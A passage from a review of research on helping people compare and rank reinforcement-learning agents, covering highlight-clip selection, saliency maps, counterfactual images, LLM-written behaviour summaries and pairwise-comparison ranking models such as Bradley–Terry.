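| Diverse | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |
| Expected from guessing | 33% | 50% |

People who saw random or critical clips did much worse than chance on the behaviour task. They had watched an agent that was good at reaching its goal, so they probably chose the video where it succeeded, though Frost and colleagues don't report which wrong answers people gave. People who saw diverse clips did significantly better, but only about as well as chance, so the diverse clips seem to have removed a false impression without giving people a correct one.

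On the success task, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Frost and colleagues did not test why diverse clips helped on only one task, but the design suggests a reason. A viewer who assumes that an agent always does what it did in the clips will get the behaviour task wrong nearly every time.

The success task used two agents, and the random and critical clips all started in the top-left room. One agent could succeed only from that room, so the same viewer would predict success everywhere and be right about one room in four. The other could succeed only from the bottom-right room, so the viewer would predict failure everywhere and be right about three rooms in four. If the questions covered all rooms equally, this viewer would average 50% accuracy. The random and critical clips were therefore less misleading on this task, so the diverse clips had less room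 to improve accuracy. With only about 20 people per group, the study could also easily have missed a real improvement of a few points.

None of the groups did well. Each agent failed from three of the four rooms, so with questions spread equally across the rooms, always predicting failure would have been correct 75% of the time. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. The diverse clips showed that this was false, but ten clips may have been too few for participants to learn which rooms an agent failed from.

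### Copying actions or inferring goals

The impression a clip gives also depends on how viewers apply it to situations they haven't seen. They might find the most similar situation in the summary and expect the agent to repeat its action, or they might infer the agent's goal and predict how it would get there. For example, if an agent steps right from a red tile onto a blue one, a viewer who expects repeated actions would predict another step right from the next red tile, while a viewer who infers a goal would expect the agent to head for the nearest blue tile, even if that meant going left.

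Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, built one type of summary for viewers who predict an agent's behaviour by copying its actions and another for viewers who predict it by inferring the agent's goals. For the first, their program picked the examples from which a copying algorithm could best predict the agent's other actions. For the second, it picked short trajectories that narrowed down which rewards the agent could be pursuing. In computer simulations, predictions were usually most accurate when the summary was built for the prediction method being used.

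The researchers then tested 147 Mechanical Turk workers in two settings. One was a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had a different reward. In the other, an agent treated a simulated HIV patient by giving one, both or neither of two drugs, based on six measurements shown as bars. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so that medical knowledge would not help. Each participant saw one type of summary in one setting, then predicted the agent's action in nine new situations.

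| Setting | Accuracy with summaries for copying | Accuracy with summaries for inferring goals | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured tiles | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV setting, 78% of participants described copying actions from similar cases, and only one described inferring a goal. Summaries designed for copying led to significantly better predictions (p < 0.001). In the coloured-tile setting, 27% described inferring goals and 15% described copying. The other explanations were too vague to classify. The type of summary made no significant difference to predictions in this setting, even among participants who described inferring goals.

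So the benefit of matching a summary to its viewers appeared in only one of the two settings. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may copy more when a setting is unfamiliar, but they did not test this. On the coloured tiles, people who described inferring goals were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described copying. The people who inferred goals may have understood the task better, so encouraging everyone to infer goals might not help. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that only the colours mattered.

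Participants in this study predicted actions and did not choose between agents. The distinction between an agent's goal and its skill could still matter for rankings, because agents often share a goal and differ in how well they pursue it. All three of Amir and Amir's Pac-Man agents, for instance, had learned to collect points, so a viewer who worked out that goal would still need to see which agent was best at it. In the unfamiliar room, knowing the agent's goal could even have made its failure harder to predict.

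### Diversity, frequency and success rates

One remedy, tested in several experiments, is to make the clips more varied. In the Pac-Man study, the diversity rule in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clearly improved accuracy for one of three pairs of agents. The diverse starting points used by Frost and colleagues helped on one of two tasks. Sequeira and Gervasio also used a diversity rule. They measured the distance between two moments as the difference in game score, then chose the set of clips whose largest and smallest distances had the highest product. But they applied this rule to every summary with more than one clip, so their study can't show how much it helped.

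Variety also has a drawback, because it can make agents harder to compare. In the example with agents A and B, the most varied summary would contain one clip of each result: both succeed, only A succeeds, only B succeeds and both fail. Each agent would succeed in two of the four clips, and the viewer would have no reason to prefer A because the clips would not show how often each result occurs. Participants in the Frogger study were least confident with the summary that had one clip of each kind, and Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the mixture made the agents harder to judge.

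Telling viewers how often each kind of situation occurs would address this problem. A caption could state that A alone succeeds in 24% of scenarios and B alone in 14%, so viewers would not have to treat the clips as equally typical. Sequeira and Gervasio tested frequency as a rule for picking clips but did not show viewers the frequencies. They suggest adding short descriptions of what each clip is meant to convey.

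*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns that showing each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately may mislead people about what the agents will do as a team.

Some evidence suggests that captions can slightly change how people interpret robot videos. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, tested captions on 9,341 people in six countries. The captions disclosed whether a video used computer-generated images or a human operating the robot remotely. They raised the share of correct answers about where a robot could do its task by 1.5 percentage points, and about which tasks it could do by 1.2 points. Nakajima detected no improvement in these answers when the same people later watched videos without captions. The captions did not mention how often the robot succeeded, so this is only indirect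 evidence about frequency labels.

The most direct correction would be to show each agent's success rate beside its clips. Sequeira and Gervasio proposed adding such performance figures but did not test them. If the rates were reliable, viewers would need the clips mainly to see how each agent fails. This matters to someone who would accept a slow robot but not one that breaks things.

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested how people without robotics training use success rates, but not alongside selected clips. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 from the analysis. Before watching a robot arm attempt a household task, participants read different combinations of success rates and failure descriptions for that task or a similar one. The researchers chose at random whether to show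 a success or a failure, in proportion to the robot's real success rate, without favouring more dramatic videos.

Higher success rates made people more comfortable with the robot. Of the four kinds of information, only the success rate for the requested task significantly improved their predictions, which were then correct 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average, so always predicting success would have been correct slightly more often. However, Sheidlower and colleagues inferred these predictions from confidence ratings and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure, which may have lowered the 61.9% figure. When participants were most confident that a robot would succeed, the success rate they had read averaged only about 76%.

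## Adding saliency maps, altered images or written summaries

Besides choosing better clips, researchers have tried explaining more about each moment or replacing the clips with a written description. To test whether an added explanation helps, a study has to keep the clips the same, because each explanation is tied to a moment in the game and the choice of moment may account for most of the benefit.

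### Green highlighting on Pac-Man clips

In 2021, Huber and colleagues tested saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most influenced an agent's choice. Their videos showed these areas in green.

To make a map, the program starts with the Q-value of the action the agent chose and traces it back through the neural network, one layer at a time. It divides each neuron's share of that value among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions. For example, if a neuron has a share of 12 and three neurons contributed 3, 1 and −2 to it, they receive 9, 3 and 0. Between the layers that detect visual patterns, a stricter rule gives the whole 12 to the largest contributor. This keeps the green areas small. Without it, they covered nearly every object in the maze.

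The study used three agents that played the Atari version of Ms Pac-Man. The regular agent learned from the game score, the power-pill agent earned rewards only for eating power pellets, and the fear-ghosts agent learned from the score but lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. The agent with the higher average score over 10,000 recorded steps counted as the better one. The score was not visible in the videos.

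Huber and colleagues divided 133 Mechanical Turk workers into four groups. Two groups saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and two saw random clips, and one of each two also saw saliency maps. The random clips came from ten different sets so that no single set could decide the result. Participants first described each agent's strategy. They then compared all three pairs of agents, choosing which agent in each pair they would like to play on their behalf, and earned ten cents for each correct choice. The comparison results exclude 11 people who had not watched enough of the videos.

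| Clips | Correct choices without maps | Correct choices with maps | Difference made by maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% | 11 points (p = 0.062) |
| Highlights | 70% | 71% | 1 point (p = 0.307) |
| Difference made by highlights | 16 points (p = 0.014) | 6 points (p = 0.180) | |

The only significant difference is between highlights and random clips when both are shown without saliency maps. People who saw random clips without maps may have done no better than the 50% expected from guessing, since the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 45% to 64%.

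The maps made almost no difference to people who already had highlights. The 11-point gain with random clips is weak evidence that the maps help, partly because these tests could detect only an improvement. A test that could also detect harm would give a p-value of about 0.12.

Highlights added 16 points without maps but only 6 with them. Huber and colleagues suggest that people with well-chosen clips had less reason to rely on the maps, which would explain why the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains. But with only about 30 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. Averaged across the table, highlights added 11 points and maps added 6, so the choice of clips probably mattered more than the maps, though the study did not test this difference directly.

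### What people took from the maps

The strategy descriptions suggest why the maps helped so little. Among people who saw highlights, those with maps wrote slightly better descriptions (average score 2.13, against 1.50 without maps, p = 0.088), mainly because more of them noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. But all three agents did this, so noticing it gave people no reason to prefer one to another.

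Participants also chose up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent. With random clips, the average score was 1.5 without saliency maps and 0.73 with them. The test for an improvement gave p = 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035. If the maps misled participants about which objects mattered, it is harder to believe that the maps helped them choose between agents.

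Viewers can easily misread a saliency map. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good when the green areas were spread widely, because the agent seemed to take more into account. The wide spread actually meant that the agent had not yet learned which information mattered. Few people in the main study mentioned the maps when they explained their choices.

Seventeen participants in the comparison task had taken a course in AI or done research in it. Those with highlights and maps made 2.5 correct choices out of three on average, and those with highlights alone made 1.6. These averages come from groups of only four and five people, so they are at most weak evidence that maps suit people who know how such agents learn. Huber and colleagues suggest that the maps may be more useful to developers for debugging than to ordinary users for judging agents.

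The maps depended on what the network had learned, but they hardly differed from one action to another. A map could therefore show that a ghost mattered without showing whether it made the agent turn left or right.

### Images in which the agent would act differently

An altered image can show what would have to change for the agent to act differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Pac-Man agent that doesn't take the shortest path to a pellet. The agent might be avoiding a nearby ghost, or it might not have recognised the path. If it takes the shortest path when the ghost is removed from the image, it was probably avoiding the ghost.

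To make such images, the researchers sort screens from the game by the action the agent chose. They then train a neural network to turn a screen from one group into a screen that could belong to another, such as turning a "left" screen into a "right" one. A second network learns to distinguish real screens from altered ones and to predict the agent's action. The first network tries to reduce a total penalty:

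penalty = unrealistic appearance + wrong predicted action + 10 × failure to recover the original

For the last part, the network turns the altered screen back into a "left" screen and compares the result with the original. This discourages changes that are irrelevant to the action.

The network is trained against a prediction of the agent's action rather than the agent itself, so an altered screen may not change what the agent does. The three Pac-Man agents took the intended action on 59%, 49% and 46% of altered screens, compared with 28%, 20% and 20% for an earlier method. Even with the better method, about half of the altered images would mislead viewers about what the agent would do.

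The user study included 81 Mechanical Turk workers after exclusions. All saw five important moments for each agent, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and shown as still images with the agent's action. A control group of 30 saw nothing more, while 28 people also saw altered images from the earlier method and 23 also saw altered images from the new one. Both of these groups could move a slider to blend each original into its altered version.

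The new images helped people understand what the agents were trying to do. Participants had to pick the object that mattered most to each agent, such as power pellets. The average score out of three was 1.65 with the new images, 1.18 with the earlier ones and 0.8 in the control group. The gap between the new images and the control group was significant (p = 0.001), but exclusions may have widened it. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group and then removed some, including those who never looked at the altered images. The control group had no altered images, so this check could not remove its less attentive members.

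This better understanding did not help people choose between agents. For each of three pairs, participants said which agent would score more points and which would survive longer. The researchers left out one of the six questions because the two agents survived for almost the same time. The groups did not differ significantly. Tests for an advantage of the new images gave p = 0.852 against the control group and p = 0.876 against the earlier images. Values this far above 0.5 mean that people with the new images tended to do slightly worse than the others, though the differences could easily be due to chance.

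### The highest scorer and the longest survivor

Which agent in this study was better depends on whether they are judged by score or survival. The blue-ghost agent learned from the ordinary game score, in which blue ghosts are worth the most points. The power-pill agent earned rewards only for power pellets, and the fear-ghost agent earned a small reward for every step it stayed alive.

| Agent | Average score | Average steps survived | Points per 100 steps |
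|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | 2,035.6 | 708 | 287 |
| Power-pill | 1,488.0 | 696 | 214 |
| Fear-ghost | 944.4 | 6,490 | 15 |

The blue-ghost agent scored more than twice as much as the fear-ghost agent, but the fear-ghost agent survived about nine times as long. Ranking the three agents by survival instead of score moves the fear-ghost agent from last to first and reverses the order of two of the three pairs.

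Asking about points and survival separately makes clear which one counts, but people still need to know how the two are related. Huber and colleagues note that people often expect an agent that survives longer to collect more points. Suppose a viewer correctly sees that the fear-ghost agent avoids danger and will outlive both others, and so gets two of the five questions right. If the viewer also assumes that it will score more, they get two others wrong and can only guess at the fifth. They would average 2.5 out of five, the same as by guessing, even though they understood the agent's strategy.

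Viewers would need to know how many points the ghosts are worth to avoid this mistake. Eating four in a row earns 200 + 400 + 800 + 1,600 = 3,000 points, over three times the fear-ghost agent's average for a whole game. Altered images can show that an agent avoids ghosts, but not how many points it loses by doing so. Explaining the scoring with a few examples might do more to help people compare these agents than another explanation of their decisions.

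### Replacing the clips with text

A written summary can describe patterns across many more games than a person would watch. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to write such summaries. An expanded version, *From Actions to Words*, appeared in 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents.

Their main test used a small grid room in which an agent must find a key and unlock a door within 70 steps. At each step, a program records in text what the agent can see and what it does, such as "turn left". The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, these records for 50 attempts by each agent and asked it to describe the agent's behaviour for non-technical readers.

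The model wrote ten summaries of each agent. Another program converted each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists and selected the summary whose list was fifth closest to the average. According to Admoni and colleagues, summaries near the average tend to be general and those further away more specific, so choosing the fifth closest was a compromise.

Graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning checked the text against two-minute videos of the agents. In the 2026 version, they supported about 84% of its points on average, counting partial agreement as half. All of them rejected the claim that one agent frequently checked for walls.

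The sample summary that Admoni and colleagues printed has other mistakes. It refers to 70 attempts, but they recorded 50, and 70 was the limit on steps. It also includes the inference that the agent can see only a short distance, whereas the researchers describe that agent as able to see everything in front of it. The second mistake would matter in a comparison, because one of the other agents was short-sighted. Newer language models might make fewer such mistakes, but a reader with only the text could not spot them.

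### Three in four preferred the text

For the user study, the researchers recruited 200 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and analysed the answers of 192. Each person first watched a two-minute video of one agent, then rated a text summary and a set of highlight clips of the same agent. Half saw the text before the clips. When asked which gave a better understanding of the agent's overall behaviour, 75.5% chose the text. Several said the text explained why the agent acted as it did, whereas they had to work this out for themselves from the clips.

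The language model was given only descriptions of situations, actions and rewards, not the agent's Q-values or the workings of its network, so any reasons it gave were guesses based on the agent's behaviour. People who watch the clips also have to guess, but readers may not realise that a confident written explanation is a guess.

The study's design also favoured the text. Participants had already watched two minutes of the agent, so highlight clips showed them more footage of it, while the text described what they had seen. One of the eight rating questions was whether the summary added insights not apparent from the video. Someone choosing an agent from a summary would probably not have watched such a video first, and so might find clips more useful than these participants did.

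### Matching a summary to an agent

The same people then did a task with correct answers. They saw a summary of one agent and three videos of about 20 seconds each, and chose the video that showed the same agent. Each person did this three times, and their summaries were either all text or all highlight clips. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Agent in the summary | Success rate at unlocking the door | Difference between text and clips | Odds ratio |
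|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 93% | Not significant (p = 0.31) | 0.58 |
| Random | 0% | Not significant (p = 0.41) | 0.76 |
| Short-sighted | 77% | Not significant (p = 0.39) | 1.39 |

People did better than chance with both formats. The odds ratios fall on both sides of 1, so neither format did better on all three questions. The study was too small to establish that the text performed equally well or better, although both versions of the paper describe it that way. If 60% of one group and 70% of the other had been right, a test with 96 people in each group would have missed the difference about 70% of the time.

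Confidence differed on only one question. People who read about the short-sighted agent were more confident than those who watched its clips (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more accurate. Participants strongly preferred text, but it did not detectably improve their ability to recognise agents.

The altered Pac-Man images had nearly the opposite effect, improving people's understanding without making them more satisfied. On the understanding task, the test for whether people were more satisfied than the control group gave p = 0.996, which suggests that they liked the images less than having no explanation. Some complained about visual flaws in the images. As in the Frogger study, people's satisfaction was a poor guide to how much an explanation helped.

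Matching is an objective test, but it doesn't require judging quality. The summary of the short-sighted agent, for instance, includes its habits of moving forward until blocked and keeping to the right-hand wall. Anyone who sees an agent doing this in a video can match the video to the summary without knowing whether it is a good way to find a key. Someone might also see that one agent reaches the door more often than another but be unable to match either to a description of its habits.

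The study did not ask participants to rank these three agents, though they might well have done so correctly, since the agents' success rates were so far apart. Their accuracy at matching does not show whether they could rank the agents, because the two tasks require different knowledge.

A comparison based on these summaries would also need to account for the performance figures they contain. The language model received the rewards, along with instructions to include numbers such as steps taken and success rates. According to the sample summary, successful attempts took about 15 to 25 steps and often earned close to the maximum reward. People could rank agents using only such figures, so a correct ranking would not show that the description of the agent's behaviour had helped. One solution would be to give some participants the text without its figures and others the figures alone. *From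 Actions to Words* proposes, as future work, summaries that contrast two or more policies, which would make such a test more relevant to choosing between agents.

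## Why correct pairwise choices do not guarantee a correct ranking

With searched clips, participants in Du and colleagues' study chose the better of two robots 95% of the time, but ranked three robots correctly only 65% of the time. Accuracy drops partly because whole rankings are scored strictly, and partly because each ranking involves several pairs, which gives people more chances to make a mistake. People may also judge each pair less accurately when they have to rank.

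We can calculate how much of the drop the scoring and the extra pairs can explain on their own. Du and colleagues didn't do this, and neither did Dodge and colleagues for their six board-game agents. The calculations here that link pairs to orders are this report's own, based on the published results.

### How a few errors add up

Suppose someone judges each of the three pairs separately and has a 95% chance of being right each time. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all three right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%.

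Mistakes may well be related, since someone who misunderstood the task could get every pair wrong. Whether or not they are, the counts limit how many sets of three answers could be entirely right. Participants gave 120 answers about searched clips, which make 40 sets of three, and six of the answers were wrong. Each wrong answer can spoil only one set, so at least 34 of the 40 sets (85%) were entirely right. At most 38 (95%) were, which would happen if all six mistakes fell in two sets.

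The share of sets with all three answers right also cannot exceed the share of correct answers about the hardest pair. If all six mistakes were about the middle and best robots, 34 of the 40 answers about that pair were correct, so exactly 85% of the sets were entirely right.

If people had ranked the robots as accurately as they chose between pairs of them, 34 to 38 of the 40 rankings (85% to 95%) should have been correct, but only 26 (65%) were. With only 40 rankings, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 78%, still below 85%. Accumulated pairwise errors therefore don't seem to explain the whole drop, and people probably judged the pairs less accurately when they ranked.

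This conclusion is not certain, because the 95% is also an estimate. The true accuracy on pairs could have been as low as 90%, which would put the lower limit for whole rankings at 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%, inside the interval.

The results for random clips need no such explanation. People chose correctly 54% of the time, so the share who got all three pairs right could have been anything from 0% to 54%, and 30% of the rankings were correct. If mistakes were unrelated, about 16% of people would get all three pairs right. Others would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but would still have to submit a ranking. If they dropped one of these preferences at random, another 4% of rankings would be correct, for a total of 20%. At that rate, 12 or more of 40 rankings would be correct about one time in ten. Given the number of answers, the true accuracy on pairs could also have been 63%, in which case the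 expected share of correct rankings would be 30%.

### Why ranking may be harder

Du and colleagues describe ranking as the more difficult task but did not test why. The layout had changed, which may have made the clips less revealing and ranking harder.

Memory could also matter, because people had to remember how each robot had behaved across three clips to rank them, and could tell the robots apart only by number.

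They also had to combine what they had seen into one ranking. The search found a different crowd for each pair, so the middle robot faced one crowd when paired with the worst robot and another when paired with the best. It might have crossed the first smoothly and struggled in the second. Someone who ranked the robots by their overall impression of each would have compared performances in crowds of different difficulty. Judging each clip separately avoids this problem, but the viewer then has to remember three verdicts and resolve any contradiction between them.

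Du and colleagues suggest running all the robots through the same scenario in a single search, which they think might convey whole rankings more accurately. However, a crowd that shows the difference between the best two robots might not show the difference between the worst two, so one clip may not be enough.

### Scoring a ranking by its pairs

Counting the correct pairs in each ranking shows how much worse people must have judged the pairs when ranking all three robots. The 26 correct rankings contain 78 correct pairs. A wrong ranking has at most two correct pairs, which happens when someone swaps two neighbours, so the other 14 rankings add at most 28. At most 106 of the 120 pairs were therefore correct, or 88%. If the wrong rankings were spread evenly across the five possible wrong orders, 79% of pairs would be correct.

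People ordered 88% of pairs correctly when they ranked the agents, but this still meant 14 mistakes, compared with six when they chose between two agents at a time. The eight extra mistakes could account for the shortfall in correct rankings, because one mistake in each of eight correct rankings would reduce the number from 34 to 26. A drop of only 7 percentage points in pairwise accuracy can therefore lower exact-order accuracy by 20 points.

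Kendall's tau is a standard measure based on the same idea:

τ = (correct pairs − wrong pairs) / all pairs

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random guessing averages 0. The ranking loss used by Dodge and colleagues, also known as total displacement, adds up how many places each agent is from its correct position instead of counting the pairs in the wrong order.

How well the least successful participant in the board-game study did depends on the measure. This person ranked the agents 2, 3, 4, 1, 6, 5, so no agent was in the right place. But 11 of the 15 pairs were in the right order, which gives a tau of (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. The four wrong pairs were agent 1 with agents 2, 3 and 4, and agent 5 with agent 6. The total displacement was 8, still better than the average for guesses.

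The number of wrong pairs is always between half the total displacement and the full total. The total displacements that Dodge and colleagues report average 3.8, which would mean 1.9 to 3.8 wrong pairs per person, or 75% to 87% of pairs right. One of these totals appears to be wrong, since that participant's individual displacements add up to 6, not 4. Correcting it raises the average to 4.0.

The individual placements are also detailed enough to reconstruct all ten rankings. Together, the rankings order 129 of 150 pairs correctly (86%), and their average tau is 0.72, but only two of the ten are perfect. Most mistakes were between neighbouring agents.

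| Agents | People who put them in the right order | Games the better agent won against the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 of 10 | 72.6% |
| 2 and 3 | 8 of 10 | 66.8% |
| 3 and 4 | 7 of 10 | 52.6% |
| 4 and 5 | 5 of 10 | 59.2% |
| 5 and 6 | 9 of 10 | 90.9% |

People put neighbouring agents in the right order 72% of the time and more distant agents 93% of the time. Agents 4 and 5 were the hardest pair to order, although agents 3 and 4 were more evenly matched in their games.

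A ranking is perfect if every neighbouring pair is in the right order. Multiplying the five shares in the table gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18, so we would expect about two perfect rankings out of ten from these error rates. The accumulated errors are enough to explain the low exact-order accuracy here. However, the study had no separate pairwise task, so it can't show whether people would have judged the same pairs better one at a time.

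Many of the mistakes would not have mattered to someone who wanted a single good agent. Seven people put agent 1 first and the other three put agent 2 first, so everyone's top choice was one of the two best agents.

### Building a ranking from many people's choices

Researchers can build a ranking from many people's pairwise choices, so nobody has to rank several agents at once. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 8,500 such choices to compare six robot control programs. Crowdworkers watched two videos of simulated robots attempting the same task from the same starting conditions, then chose the better performance or called it a tie, and explained why. According to Jangir and colleagues, asking for a written reason made the answers more accurate.

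The simplest way to combine the choices is by win rate, the share of an agent's comparisons that it wins. Win rate can mislead if some agents face harder opponents than others. Suppose people compare agents A and B 60 times and prefer A 48 times. They compare B and C 15 times and prefer B 10 times, and nobody compares A with C.

| Agent | Wins | Comparisons | Win rate | Bradley–Terry ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
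| A | 48 | 60 | 80% | 8 |
| B | 22 | 75 | 29% | 2 |
| C | 5 | 15 | 33% | 1 |

C ranks above B by win rate, even though people preferred B to C twice as often as the reverse. B's win rate is low because most of its comparisons were against A.

The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each agent an ability, θ, and assuming that people prefer agent *i* to agent *j* with probability

*P*(*i* over *j*) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

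A computer then finds the abilities that make the observed choices most likely. In the example, these are 8 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The model predicts that people prefer A to B 8/10 = 80% of the time and B to C 2/3 = 67% of the time, which matches the choices. It also predicts that they would prefer A to C 8/9 = 89% of the time, although nobody compared those two. Only the ratios between abilities matter, so 16, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. Jangir and colleagues excluded ties when fitting the model.

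In the crowd-robot study, combining participants' pairwise choices would have produced the correct ranking, although about one in three individual rankings was wrong. Each pair of searched clips received about 40 answers, and only six answers were wrong across all pairs, so a large majority must have favoured the better robot in every pair.

But a majority vote corrects only mistakes that most people don't make. If a clip makes the worse robot look better to 60% of viewers, asking more people makes the wrong result more likely. And someone choosing an agent alone can't take a majority vote.

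### Different tasks and missing comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that every comparison happens under the same conditions. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoboArena* that this assumption is false when the task varies. If a task is so easy that both robots nearly always succeed, or so hard that both nearly always fail, the result is weak evidence of which is better. A robot may also be good at one kind of task and poor at others.

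This version of the model therefore sorts comparisons into groups of tasks, each with its own difficulty, and allows a robot to be better or worse at one group than its overall ability suggests. It learns all this from people's preferences, without anyone labelling the tasks. In effect, it multiplies the chance that one robot succeeds at a task by the chance that the other fails. If A succeeds 70% of the time and B 40%, the chance that only A succeeds is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and the chance that only B does is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. On an easier task, where A succeeds 98% of the time and B 95%, those chances fall to about 5% and 2%.

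Atreya and colleagues ranked seven robot control programs from 612 pairwise comparisons. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and ran the real robots without knowing which program was which. To check the ranking, the researchers also ran all seven programs on every task, which took 4,284 runs. The pairwise ranking was closer to the ranking from this exhaustive test than the ranking from conventional testing on a fixed set of tasks was. The evaluators worked in robotics laboratories and watched whole attempts, so the result supports combining pairwise choices into a ranking but does not show that laypeople can judge from short clips.

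The number of answers needed to compare every pair grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each pair needs several answers. The Bradley–Terry model can work with missing pairs, as it did for A and C, but its estimates then depend more on the assumption that a single ability explains all of an agent's results. *RoboColosseum* (2026), another robot evaluation based on pairwise comparisons, tested a method that selects which robots to compare next. The method helped most when there were few comparisons.

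*RoboColosseum* also checked whether such rankings are repeatable. The researchers repeatedly split the test sites into two halves and made a separate ranking from each. For two types of robot, the halves agreed on about 85% of pairs on average (Kendall's tau of 0.70), but agreement varied between types. A ranking based on many people's choices may therefore still put some close competitors in the wrong order. The two halves can also agree on a wrong order if people at every site make the same mistake.

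### When preferences go round in a circle

Pairwise choices sometimes can't form a ranking. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no order fits all three choices. If people are right about each pair with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, the share who contradict themselves in this way is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 5% when accuracy is 95% and 25% when it is 54%. Asking for a ranking forces people to resolve the contradiction, but not necessarily correctly.

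A group's pairwise preferences can form a cycle even if each member is consistent. Suppose one third of viewers care most about speed and rank three robots A, B, C. Another third care most about safety and rank them B, C, A, and the rest care most about smoothness and rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of viewers then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each robot wins half its comparisons, so win rates and the Bradley–Terry model both give a three-way tie, even though every viewer has a clear favourite.

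The agents' own results can be circular too, as in rock, paper, scissors. This didn't happen in the board-game study, where each agent won most of its games against every agent ranked below it.

### Ranking agents by how human they look

In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (2025), Guo, Chen and colleagues built a ranking from pairs of videos without asking anyone to order the whole set. Their agents controlled a simulated robot hand that opened a door, hammered a nail, twirled a pen or moved a ball. Nineteen evaluators watched two videos at a time and chose the one that looked more human.

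Comparing every pair among the seven agents and a human demonstration would have taken 28 questions. To limit fatigue, Guo and colleagues asked at most 17, using a small tournament that mixed knockout rounds with a round robin. They ranked the videos by win rate and used the evaluators' confidence only to break ties. The human demonstration won 74% of its comparisons, followed by an agent that used short sequences of movements learned from people, which won 71%.

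In a knockout, the winners of early rounds face other winners, so their win rates can understate how good they are. The eight published rates average exactly 50%, which suggests that the videos appeared about equally often, but some videos may still have been paired with stronger opponents than others. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the same answers would have accounted for this.

The agents that looked more human did not always perform better. The agent that won 71% of its comparisons completed 52% of its attempts at the four tasks. An agent trained with the same algorithm, but without the human movements, won only 38% of its comparisons but completed 68% of its attempts. An agent that copied human demonstrations won 43% of its comparisons and completed 11% of its attempts. Pairwise choices can rank agents only on the quality people were asked to compare, and this study did not ask which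 agent performed better.

### Comparing groups of clips

Another way to collect more comparisons is to let people judge several clips at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for people who train agents by stating which behaviour they prefer. Users put clips into two groups and say which group is closer to what they want. The program turns that answer into enough pairwise preferences to use every clip at least once, so a group of five and a group of three produce five preferences.

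Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used both this tool and an ordinary pairwise one to teach a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. They spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each tool. They had exact instructions for judging the robot, with height as a tiebreaker, and the researchers checked their preferences against the robot's true reward.

| Tool | Preferences collected | Error rate |
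|---|---|---|
| Pairs | – | 12.8% |
| Groups | 86.7% more than with pairs | 10.8% |

One answer about two groups counts as several preferences, so the extra preferences do not mean that people made 86.7% more decisions. Participants could also choose some of the comparisons, so they may have picked easier ones. Kompatscher and colleagues report no significance test for the difference in error rates, and with ten people it could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the group tool as more efficient but harder to use, and one who did well with both tools called it "more cognitively demanding".

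A simulation in the same study suggests that preferences from groups may also be less informative. With the same number of preferences, agents trained on groups chosen by the program did worse than agents trained on single pairs (p = 0.035). Training on groups was again better when the simulated user chose groups that ranged from poor to good behaviour.

Even these experts, with clear instructions, misjudged roughly one pair in eight. If people compared three agents in pairs with that accuracy, and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 70% would rank all three correctly. But the clips showed one robot at different stages of learning rather than several finished agents, and some may have been very hard to tell apart. The study did not test whether people without training could sort agents into better and worse groups, which might be enough for a buyer who only needs a shortlist.

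## How study design shapes the accuracy figures

The experiments on choosing and ranking agents differ in too many ways for their percentages to be compared directly. In the table, "within-subject" means that each person saw every condition, and "between-subject" means that each person saw only one.

| Study | Participants | Agents | Performance gap | Compared with | Judgement | Design | Main result |
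|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir, first experiment | 40 | 3 | Better agent scored 21% to 69% more | Opening clips, random clips | Pairs | Within-subject | Highlights beat random clips (odds ratio 2.38) |
| Amir and Amir, second experiment | 48 | 3 | As above | Random clips | Pairs | Within-subject | Varied highlights beat random clips (odds ratio 5.15) |
| Huber and colleagues, 2021 | 122 analysed | 3 | Agents had different rewards | Random clips | Pairs | Between-subject | 70% with highlights, 54% with random clips (no saliency maps) |
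| Amitai and Amir, Frogger | 74 | 3 | Better agent scored 10% to 120% more | Separate highlights | Pairs | Between-subject | Contrastive clips 24 to 49 points better |
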